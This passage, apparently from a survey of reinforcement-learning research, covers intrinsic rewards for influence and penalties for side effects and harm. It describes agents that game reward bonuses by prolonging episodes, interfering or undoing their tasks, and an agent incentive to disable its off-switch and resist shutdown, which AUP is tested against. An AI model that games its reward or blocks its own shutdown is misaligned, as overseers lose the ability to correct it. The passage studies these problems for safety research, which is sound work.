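to the total for every policy. If *c* is 1 and γ is 0.95, that is 20, whether the agent pushes boxes or walks in circles. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to behave differently. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses a more general condition: an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged if the total it contributes from any point onwards doesn't depend on the action chosen there.

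If an agent gets a reward of 1 for almost every action, only the exceptions influence what it learns. The reward is equivalent to a constant 1 plus a penalty of 1 in the few states where the agent gets nothing. For the but-for test over the whole state, these are the states where no action makes any difference, such as when a game character is falling. The agent would learn to avoid falling, even if the best route included a jump.

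In a task that can end, even a constant bonus of *c* per step can change what the agent does, because its total over *T* steps, *c*(1 − γ*ᵀ*) / (1 − γ), grows with *T*. Suppose an agent can finish a task in five steps for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.95, that reward is worth 8.1 at the start, and a bonus of 1 per step adds 4.5, for a total of 12.7. Never finishing is worth 20, so the agent will avoid the goal. It will finish only if the bonus is below about 0.53 per step.

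This problem also occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces it to the convention that an agent gets zero reward after an episode ends, which gives an agent earning positive rewards a reason to prolong the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that such an agent may go in loops instead of completing its task. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a simulated walker got a bonus for every time step it stayed upright. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus, the walker had too much trouble learning to walk, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot instead of walking.

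Rewarding longer episodes can also help, if failure ends them. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in the Atari game *Breakout*. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves a similar result for a memory task in which the agent has to repeat a sequence and a mistake ends the episode. Any non-negative bonus computed from the agent's observations leaves the best policies unchanged, because more correct answers also mean a longer episode. In one version of the task, this holds only if the agent discounts the future lightly enough. Burda and colleagues also note that a constant negative reward makes the agent end the episode as fast as it can. Penalties on influence risk the same effect.

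Burda and colleagues wanted to study curiosity without this side effect, so they removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. Death then returns the agent to the start of the game, and rewards keep adding up as in an endless task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses a related fix, which adds an endless final state to every episode. With this fix, a constant bonus would cancel out only if the agent kept receiving it in the final state.

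### Standing beside the box

Restricting the but-for test to one object stops the reward from being constant, because the object is out of the agent's reach most of the time. But the result still depends only on the state, so if passing the test earns a reward of 1, the agent in the box state gets 1 whether it goes left or stays. If it goes left, the box moves with it, so it is still beside the box at the next step and gets 1 again.

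This works until the box reaches a wall. "Left" then no longer moves it, and the reward stops until the agent has walked round to another side. An agent that never pushes the box loses nothing, so staying still is always among the best policies and is strictly better than pushing the box the last cell to the wall. If the task is to push boxes into corners, where nothing can push them out, the bonus discourages the agent from completing it.

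A measure based on mutual information has had a similar result. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work by Guckelsberger and colleagues, who wanted to create a formidable video-game opponent. One of the opponent's aims was to maximise the mutual information between its actions and the player's future state. Agents with this aim tended to stay near the player.

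### Why CAI does more than hover

Seitzer and colleagues gave a robot arm in FetchPickAndPlace a reward for CAI, the mutual information between the action and one object's next state, and no reward for the task. Within 2,000 episodes, the arm had learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. It learned this even though CAI also scores states rather than actions, which might lead one to expect the arm to stop beside the object and stay there.

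This is probably because CAI also measures *how much* the action matters. In a small example world, seen from the side, the agent can hold and carry a box. The table is based on five equally likely actions (left, right, up, down and stay).

| Situation | Possible next positions of the box | But-for test | CAI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| box out of reach | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| beside the box, able to push it one way | 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
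| holding the box on the table | 4 | 1 | 1.92 |
| holding the box in the air | 5 | 1 | 2.32 |

The but-for test gives an agent beside the box no extra credit for gripping or lifting it. CAI more than doubles when the agent grips the box, because most of the agent's movements then move the box too. It rises again when the agent lifts the box, because "down" and "stay" no longer have the same result. A real arm moves continuously and its CAI also depends on noise, but a firm grip and free space should raise its CAI in the same way. Rewarding a robot with a yes-or-no version of CAI would directly test this explanation.

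In an open room, a graded score over the whole state would again be nearly constant, because an agent has 2.32 bits of influence over its own position wherever it stands. An arm could earn that score by moving in empty air. Seitzer and colleagues had the algorithm use the object's coordinates, which means someone who knew the task had already decided what was worth influencing.

Given that choice, over-attribution does little harm during exploration. CAI rewards the arm for being near the object even if it then moves away, but the bonus only has to bring the agent to a state where its actions matter. Because a learning agent tries many actions at random, it will soon take one that moves the object and can learn from the result.

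Seitzer and colleagues also added CAI to the reward for the task:

*r*(*s*) = *r*(task) + λ *C*(*s*)

where λ is the weight of the bonus. With a well-chosen λ, the arm reached a success rate of 60 per cent four times faster than it did without the bonus. The comparison was a demanding one, because the algorithm without the bonus already used hindsight relabelling. If λ was too large, the bonus swamped the task reward, as one would expect of an agent that earns a lot by holding the object anywhere at all.

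CAI also has two uses that leave the reward unchanged. About 30 per cent of the arm's actions were exploratory, and choosing these by their contribution to CAI rather than at random made learning roughly twice as efficient. The algorithm could also replay episodes with high CAI more often, which made learning 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than a standard method that replays the experiences the agent predicted worst. With all three uses combined, the arm reached 95 per cent success in 3,000 episodes. A wrong score used for replay can waste some training time, but it can't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

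### Rewarding new effects

Another way to avoid rewarding the agent for standing still is to give a smaller reward for each repetition. Corcoll and colleagues did this when they tested the Controlled Effect Network as a source of rewards. They used part of an exploration method called Never Give Up, which stores a short description of each moment in an episode and gives a smaller bonus the more often the agent has already met similar moments. The descriptions normally come from an inverse model, but Corcoll and colleagues used the features in their network's controlled branch instead.

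In an empty room with no other reward, the agent with the Controlled Effect Network explored the floor fairly evenly. The agent with the inverse model spent much of its time along the walls and in corners. Corcoll and colleagues explain that actions are hard to predict there, which raises the bonus. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so the observations before and after don't show which way it tried to go.

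Another test was *Clusters*, where the agent gets a reward at the end of the episode for each box it has pushed to the matching block. A standard algorithm without a bonus failed to learn this in the time available. With a bonus from the inverse model, the agent learned to place one box. With one from the Controlled Effect Network, it quickly learned to move boxes and earned a high reward. This fits the argument that an inverse model can ignore the boxes.

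These results support the network's features, but they don't test the warning about the but-for test, because neither task rewarded an agent for passing it. The agent was rewarded for controlled effects that were new in that episode, not for control as such, so it would soon have stopped earning reward for standing beside the same box under almost any measure of control.

The network also learned from the agent's own behaviour during these tests, rather than from random play. Its baseline for a normal outcome therefore shifted as the agent improved, so habitual pushes would have received little credit. This may help exploration, since an agent that has mastered pushing should try something else.

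### Influence over other agents

Other agents are harder to influence than boxes because they can learn to ignore the attempt. Jaques and colleagues add a reward for changing what another agent does. Let *p*(*b* | *a*) be the probability that the other agent takes action *b* after the influencer takes action *a*, and let *p*(*b*) be the average of this over the actions that the influencer might have taken. The reward for *a* is

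influence(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) log₂ [ *p*(*b* | *a*) / *p*(*b*) ]

where the sum runs over the other agent's actions *b*. If there are several other agents, the influencer gets the total. It has the same form as the separate terms of CAI, but the average uses the influencer's own policy instead of random actions. The reward also goes to the action taken rather than to the state, although its expected value is again a mutual information.

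Suppose an agent moves in 10 per cent of steps and otherwise stays still. A second agent heads for some apples with probability 0.9 if it sees the first agent move, and 0.1 if it doesn't. The first agent's reward for influence is then 1.79 bits when it moves and 0.04 bits when it stays still. It could get a higher average reward by moving half the time, which would bring 0.53 bits for either action, but only if the second agent kept responding.

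Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games where agents gain individually by being selfish but do better as a group by cooperating. In *Cleanup*, agents collect apples and clean a river, and in *Harvest*, they share a limited supply of apples. In both games, groups with influencers collected more in total than groups of standard agents, which hardly learned anything in *Harvest*. These results come from the best settings tested, with five training runs each.

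In one *Cleanup* run, the influencer moved only when it was chasing an apple, so the other agents could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside their field of view. Moving more often would have made this signal less reliable, and the other agents, which learned only from the reward for apples, would have had a reason to stop following it.

A second experiment let the agents send symbols to each other and applied the influence reward to their choice of symbols. In *Cleanup*, this worked best when influence was the only thing rewarded in that choice. Jaques and colleagues argue that a listener can ignore a symbol, so it will change its behaviour only if the symbol helps it collect apples. Listeners that were more open to influence did earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. But the correlations were calculated across 100 combinations of settings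 and random starts, some of which may simply have produced agents that were better at everything. Influence was also rare, exceeding its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps.

The first two experiments used the other agents' actual policies to calculate influence. In the third, each agent learned a model of the others and used it to predict how they would have responded to a different action. Because the model was less accurate for agents out of sight, an influencer was rewarded only for influencing agents it could see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close together, though they consider that reasonable for a social reward. The influencers still did better than standard agents.

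The formula rewards influence whether or not it is helpful. An agent can change what a teammate does by blocking its path or by showing it where the apples are. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their first version could reward obstruction, although agents still cooperated in their games. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids the issue by having each agent maximise control over its own future and treat the others as interference.

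### Paying only for influence that helps the team

*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward for influence but reduces it when the team isn't benefiting. It also measures influence further into the future, because stepping out of a teammate's way may help only several moves later. For each action, a learned model predicts the next few steps, then predicts them again for each of up to 64 alternative actions. The other agents' actions are the same at the first step, and after that every agent follows its current policy. The influence score is the average distance between the teammates' predicted states after the actual action and their predicted states after each alternative.

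The method then estimates whether the team's position has improved:

advantage = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

where *r* is the team's reward for the step and *V* is the total reward it can expect from a state. A gate turns this into a number between 0 and 1, which is higher for a larger advantage, and multiplies the influence score by it. The result, times a fixed weight, is the agent's bonus.

Yu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately in *Predator Prey*, where a team chases a target, and on three maps of a benchmark based on the combat game *StarCraft*.

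| Version | Final return in *Predator Prey* | Average win rate in *StarCraft* |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 57.6 | 88.8% |
| without the gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| influence over one step only | 41.8 | 82.5% |
| no influence reward | not part of this test | 75.6% |

Both parts help, but looking further ahead helps more than the gate. On the *StarCraft* maps, the full method gained 13.2 points over having no influence reward, and the method without the gate gained 8.8. Rewarding influence indiscriminately therefore still helped there, perhaps because the agents also learned from a shared reward that serious interference would have lowered.

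The average win rate was highest with a horizon of three steps. It fell to 74.7 per cent at eight steps and 68.2 per cent at ten, both below the 75.6 per cent achieved by agents with no influence reward. The model's errors build up over a longer horizon, and at ten steps its predictions were no better than chance at distinguishing actions with large effects from actions with small ones, so the bonus was essentially noise.

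The gate doesn't solve the attribution problem, and Yu and colleagues don't claim it does. All the agents share one gate value at each step, so if one agent blocks a teammate while another wins a fight, the gate may open and reward the blocking too. The influence score also compares the actual action with every sampled alternative, so an agent that stands still beside a teammate it could have blocked gets some credit for leaving it alone. Since the gate can't go below zero, an agent whose influence is harmful loses the bonus but gets no extra penalty.

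### Copying cards

Yu and colleagues replaced actions in a model because a correlation between an agent's action and its teammates' future doesn't show that one caused the other. Belikov gives an example in which an agent with no influence still receives a reward based on mutual information.

A dealer draws a random card at each step and adds it to a stack on the table. A robot waves left if the card is red and right if it is black. Anyone who looks at the stack afterwards can work out every wave the robot made, although the waves had no effect on the cards. CAI would correctly show no influence at any single step, because it holds the current state fixed, including the card on view. But measuring a whole sequence given only its starting state would wrongly show influence, because that state doesn't include the cards still to come, which act as a hidden common cause of the waves and the stack.

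Belikov compares two rewards for a sequence of actions. Both start from log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's actual sequence after seeing the final state. The marginal objective subtracts the log probability of that sequence as judged before any card is drawn. The causal objective subtracts the log probability of each action given everything the robot had seen when it took that action.

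For *k* cards, the stack reveals the waves perfectly, so *q* is 1 and its logarithm is 0. At the start, all 2*ᵏ* possible sequences are equally likely, so the marginal objective gives a reward of *k* bits, or one bit per card. But once the robot has seen a card, its wave is certain, so the causal objective subtracts log₂ 1 = 0 and gives no reward. The table shows the rewards for other cases in bits per card.

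| What the robot does | Marginal objective | Causal objective |
|---|---|---|
| copies the cards, which stay on the table | 1 | 0 |
| copies the cards, which the dealer then removes | 0 | −1 |
| copies the cards into a notebook | 1 | 0 |
| writes "red" or "black" at random in a notebook | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, an observer can only guess each wave, so log₂ *q* is −1 per card. The causal objective is therefore not a mutual information, which can never be negative.

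The causal objective makes mistakes of its own, as the notebook example shows. A robot that copies the cards into a notebook changes the notebook but gets no reward, because the cards fully determine what it writes. A robot that writes at random gets the maximum reward, which is log₂ *K* bits for each of *K* equally likely symbols and so increases with the number of symbols.

Agents can also earn influence rewards through meaningless conversation. If one agent sends random messages from a set of eight and another gives a different, predictable reply to each, the sender earns 3 bits per exchange. When both agents maximise empowerment and take turns sending, each can earn the full 3 bits without the two achieving anything together. The listeners in Jaques and colleagues' second experiment had some protection against this, because they chose their movements only to collect apples and had no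 reason to respond to meaningless symbols.

An agent on its own could get stuck in the same way on a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and always gives reward. Belikov doubts that changing the reward can fix this, and suggests changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and an agent with too little left would lose precise control of its movements, which would lower its mutual information with what happens next. It would have to leave the switch regularly to recharge. The experiment is only a proposal so far, and he expects it would be harder to set up in environments without a natural equivalent of food.

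## Using influence to measure side effects and harm

Designers can also penalise influence to stop an agent from changing things its task doesn't require it to change. They can reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but they can't list everything it might damage on the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early review of how learning systems can cause accidents, points out that side effects may vary less from task to task than goals do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture. The review also argues that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better.

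### Walking past a vase

One proposal in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is to penalise influence itself, so that the agent avoids positions where it could easily cause side effects. Because this penalty depends on what the agent could do, it can be the same whether or not the agent causes harm. Suppose an agent beside a vase receives a penalty of 1 whenever it passes the but-for test for the vase. One of its actions would break the vase and the others would leave it intact, so every action passes, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 whether it breaks the vase or walks past it.

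Over several steps, the penalty can even encourage damage. If the agent's route keeps it within reach of the vase for three steps, walking past incurs a total penalty of 3. If the agent breaks the vase at the first step and cannot change the pieces afterward, the total penalty is only 1. The penalty gives the agent a reason to take a detour, as the proposal intends, but no reason to be careful once it is near the vase.

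### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

Later proposals penalise the difference between the actual state and a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

*r* − β *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the first departs from the second, and β is the weight of the penalty. The weight should be large enough to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

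There are three common baselines:

- the starting state, as it was before the agent did anything;
- the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted;
- the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

To compare them, suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break at step 3 unless someone removes it. Any vase that the agent puts on the belt breaks three steps later. The run lasts ten steps, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step that ends with the vase broken in the actual state or the baseline, but not both. The last row of the table is about a different vase, which starts safely on the floor.

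| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the vase on the belt | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| takes it off at step 1 and keeps it | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| takes it off at step 1 and puts it back at step 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| puts the safe vase on the belt at step 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

If the baseline is the starting state, an agent that has nothing to do with the vase gets a penalty of 8 for leaving it on the belt and no penalty for taking it off. The agent will therefore take the vase off, even if the owner is throwing it away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, because the agent prevents a change that it didn't cause.

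The inaction baseline removes that incentive but creates another. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue the vase, and it gets its reward as soon as the vase is off the belt. The penalty is then 8 for keeping the vase and only 2 for putting it back to break. Undoing one's own effects like this is called offsetting, and here it reverses the rescue that the agent was rewarded for.

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives no penalty in any of the four cases. This removes both bad incentives, but it also lets the agent destroy the safe vase without penalty. When the agent puts that vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the end of the step, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. When the vase breaks three steps later, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it.

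Krakovna and colleagues found the first two problems in small grid worlds. In one, a belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it took the dish. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either of the two main penalties tested took the sushi off the belt. In another, the agent's task was to rescue a vase, and with the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty made it put the vase back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where 1 is the best possible score, so the penalties caused most of the bad behaviour.

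### Looking ahead

To catch delayed effects, the stepwise baseline needs a model that predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The model makes one prediction from the state after the agent's action and another from the state after the null action. If the agent puts the safe vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first prediction but not in the second, so the agent receives a penalty immediately. An agent that rescues a vase receives one penalty for taking it off the belt and would receive another for putting it back, so it leaves the vase off.

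These predictions depend even more on the null action than the simple comparison does. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if its driver does nothing. The baseline then includes the crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a related problem with an agent that jumps. The prediction assumes that the agent does nothing after leaving the ground, not even prepare to land, so the agent is penalized for a fall that it would have avoided. They suggest predicting what the agent's own policy would do instead.

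### Relative reachability

The penalty also needs a way to measure how far the actual state is from the baseline. One option is to ask how hard it would be to get back. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of E[γ*ᴺ*]

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. A simple penalty is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), which is high when the agent can't return to the baseline.

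But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a grid world where a box blocks the agent's way, pushing the box into a corner is much worse than pushing it sideways, because nothing can get it out of the corner. Yet both pushes receive the maximum penalty, because even after the sideways push, the agent can't get both itself and the box back to where they were.

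Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ*ᵧ* max(0, *R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*))

Here |*S*| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state *y*. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box sideways. With this measure, agents took the safe route under all three baselines, whereas with the simple penalty they always pushed the box into the corner.

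The measure still hardly distinguishes breaking a few vases from breaking many. Suppose the world consists of *n* vases, each intact or broken, and γ is 1. There are 2*ⁿ* states, and the agent can reach all of them from the state in which every vase is intact. Breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for breaking two vases, 0.875 for three, and almost exactly 1 for a hundred, which is only twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. This could correct the problem, but the weights would have to encode a judgment about how much each vase matters.

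Relative reachability and empowerment both depend on which states an agent can reach, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing a loss of empowerment would miss some damage. If the agent destroys one object but gains an equally large set of options from another, its empowerment stays the same. Relative reachability counts the lost states separately, so new options can't make up for them.

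### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward that the agent could expect to collect under the *i*th function after taking action *a* in state *s*. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in these values:

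reward(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ Σ*ᵢ* |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*ᵢ* *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

where ∅ is the null action and λ is the weight of the penalty. The division puts the penalty on a common scale, because the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary.

Like empowerment, AUP is based on what the agent could do, but it compares the agent's options after an action with its options after the null action. This solves the problem of walking past the vase, because walking past leaves almost every goal as attainable as before, while breaking the vase affects every goal that involves an intact vase. Turner and colleagues argue that damage usually hurts many goals at once, including the goal the designers should have specified but didn't. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one after the designers correct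 their mistake.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it also applies when the agent becomes *more* capable. Turner and colleagues want this because in some cases someone would switch the agent off if it did nothing. An agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so preventing the shutdown raises its auxiliary values. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from doing so.

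They tested these choices in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a vase back on a belt after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline with lookahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
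| AUP, comparing a single step | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The single-step version fails the off-switch test because of a delayed effect. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so its options are nearly the same whether it acts now or waits. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1 before scaling, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ of 0.996 used in these tests.

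The table is better evidence about the choice of baseline and the use of the absolute value than about whether to measure goals or states. The version of relative reachability tested used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute value instead. Each test also has one side effect, chosen in advance, in a world with very few states.

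Encouragingly, the random auxiliary goals worked. The standard setting used 30, but five were enough. If goals were unrelated, an agent would probably need far more than five before one of them happened to protect the crate.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent can create and destroy cells, and can disturb a pattern just by walking near it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game as a test, concluded that measures such as AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

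*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to the game. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each image into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to collect it, then trained on the task with a gradually increasing penalty. The task reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score compared the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have formed if the agent had never acted.

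The table compares AUP with a standard learning algorithm that had no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Agents with a cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the starting state, caused even fewer side effects than AUP agents on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the fourth task, where the world changed by itself, they usually earned nothing and wandered about. This is expected with a starting-state baseline, which penalizes agents for changes they didn't make.

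The results were much better than one would expect from the 2019 grid worlds alone, but Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain them. One auxiliary reward worked well, and using four or eight made the results worse. They suggest that the penalty may also have helped the agents learn the task, which would explain why reward sometimes rose. They tested the agents on the training levels, and results varied with the set of levels. They also acknowledge that AUP could miss damage far from the agent if that damage doesn't affect its auxiliary goals.

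### When an agent should undo its effects

The stepwise baseline prevents all offsetting, including the useful kind. Lindner and colleagues take an example from later work by Krakovna and others, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With lookahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the baseline for every later step includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

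The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close the door, because if the agent had never acted, the door would be closed and the vase intact. But this baseline also makes the agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. A stepwise penalty counts a delayed effect once, before it happens, and isn't removed if the agent then prevents the effect. A penalty based on the whole run is removed in that case, but it also falls when the agent undoes its task.

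Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by their relation to the task. Opening the door is a means to an end, so the agent should be free to undo its effects, but it should leave the vase intact because that is the purpose of the rescue. They suggest using a causal graph to identify everything that follows from reaching the goal, and letting the agent undo only its other effects. Someone must provide the graph, and they leave open how to apply the idea to tasks with no single goal state.

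Krakovna and her co-authors had proposed a simpler fix: keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for as long as the task remains done. In the conveyor-belt example, the penalty is 8 for keeping the vase and 2 for putting it back. If the agent gets a reward of 2 at every step that ends with the vase off the belt, it gets 20 by keeping the vase for all ten steps and only 2 by putting it back after one. Keeping the vase therefore adds 18 in reward and only 6 in penalties.

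Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage. The agent also has a new reason to resist being switched off, since it would lose the continuing reward. And some tasks, such as running a factory, are never finished.

Some critics want the baseline to distinguish letting a pedestrian die from letting a clock tick. Proponents reply that the baseline only filters out what the agent didn't cause, and that the distance measure has to show which of the remaining effects are serious. This division is consistent, but it makes the distance measure harder to design.

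### Size, value and weight

A measure of distance can rate a large harmless change as worse than a small terrible one. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of its waste. If one process releases a little toxic waste and another releases a lot of oxygen, the controller will prefer the toxic one. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the toxic process would still get the smaller penalty. The penalty would also discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

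AUP can register such differences if the auxiliary goals include keeping people healthy, but then the designer has to specify those goals. With random goals, AUP counts toxic waste only as far as it affects what the agent itself could later do. Turner and colleagues' argument about preserving options is therefore stronger for a broken machine that the agent uses than for a poisoned river downstream.

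Choosing the weight, λ, is also difficult. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for finishing was exactly λ. The reward for finishing was 1, so agents with λ above 1 never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight and reducing it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is safe in general, because the range of useful weights may be very narrow. In a chaotic environment, where almost any action changes a great deal, one reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to causing serious damage.

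*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight λ while the agent is running and allows any scoring function in place of AUP's *Q*-values. It uses conformal methods, statistical procedures that correct a threshold as results come in, and aims to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would remove much of the guesswork from choosing λ. But a limit on the rate gives little protection if a single bad outcome would be a disaster, and the designer still has to define "undesirable".

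### Harm as a comparison for one person

Measures of harm start from a person's welfare instead of from the state of the world. According to the most common philosophical account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. If the agent took action *a* and the outcome was *y*, the harm is

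*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*\* | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*))

where *U* is the person's utility and *y*\* ranges over the outcomes that a default action might have had on the same occasion. The probability takes into account what actually happened, so luck carries over into the imagined world. The maximum keeps gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under both treatments, 80 per cent of patients survive. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, each treatment raises average utility by 0.3 compared with no treatment, so a comparison of averages doesn't distinguish them.

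If the default action is no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm, because nobody dies who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients, and half of those would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. It also saves more of the patients who would have died, so its benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that treatment 2 is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered as those who wouldn't. A trial that recorded only survival couldn't test this assumption, just as players couldn't tell which two-button machine they had. The trial would give the same figures for both treatments, and those figures are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2.

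Changing the default reverses the ranking. If the default is treatment 2, because it is standard care, then treatment 2 causes no harm by definition. Treatment 1, which was harmless under the previous default, now harms the patients who die under it but would have survived treatment 2. If the two treatments work independently, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients.

### Paying for harm in a decision

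Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the person's utility, so that an agent accepts harm only for a larger benefit. They applied this to a model of how the drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms, fitted to clinical trial data. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 milligrams. In the model, a lower dose could avoid 90 per cent of the harm while losing only 2 per cent of the average effect.

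Harm also differs from risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. The trade can't make Alice worse off, so it causes no harm if the default is to leave her investment unchanged. Yet an assistant that penalises the variance of her return never chooses this trade, whatever the weight of the penalty. The penalty counts market fluctuations as the assistant's effects, so the assistant will cancel the investment to avoid them.

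Richens and colleagues prove that no ordinary reward, meaning one that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, will produce such an agent in every environment. Under mild conditions on what the person values, for any such reward there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent that maximises the reward causes needless harm, even if it is retrained in the new environment. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely. Whether harm counts as needless also depends on the choice of default action, so someone who disagrees with that choice can dispute that the harm is needless.

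### A default action or a default level of welfare

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that under Richens and colleagues' definition a default action can never cause harm, just as a null action always scores zero. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong.

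Their own definition uses a default level of utility, *d*. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the person's utility is below *d*;
- for some alternative action, taking the actual action instead of that alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

To compare the two definitions, suppose a healthy patient has a utility of 1, an untreated patient 0.6, and a patient with the allergic reaction 0.2, and that the drug cures everyone who isn't allergic. The first two columns of results give the amount of harm under each default action, and the last two give the verdict under each default utility.

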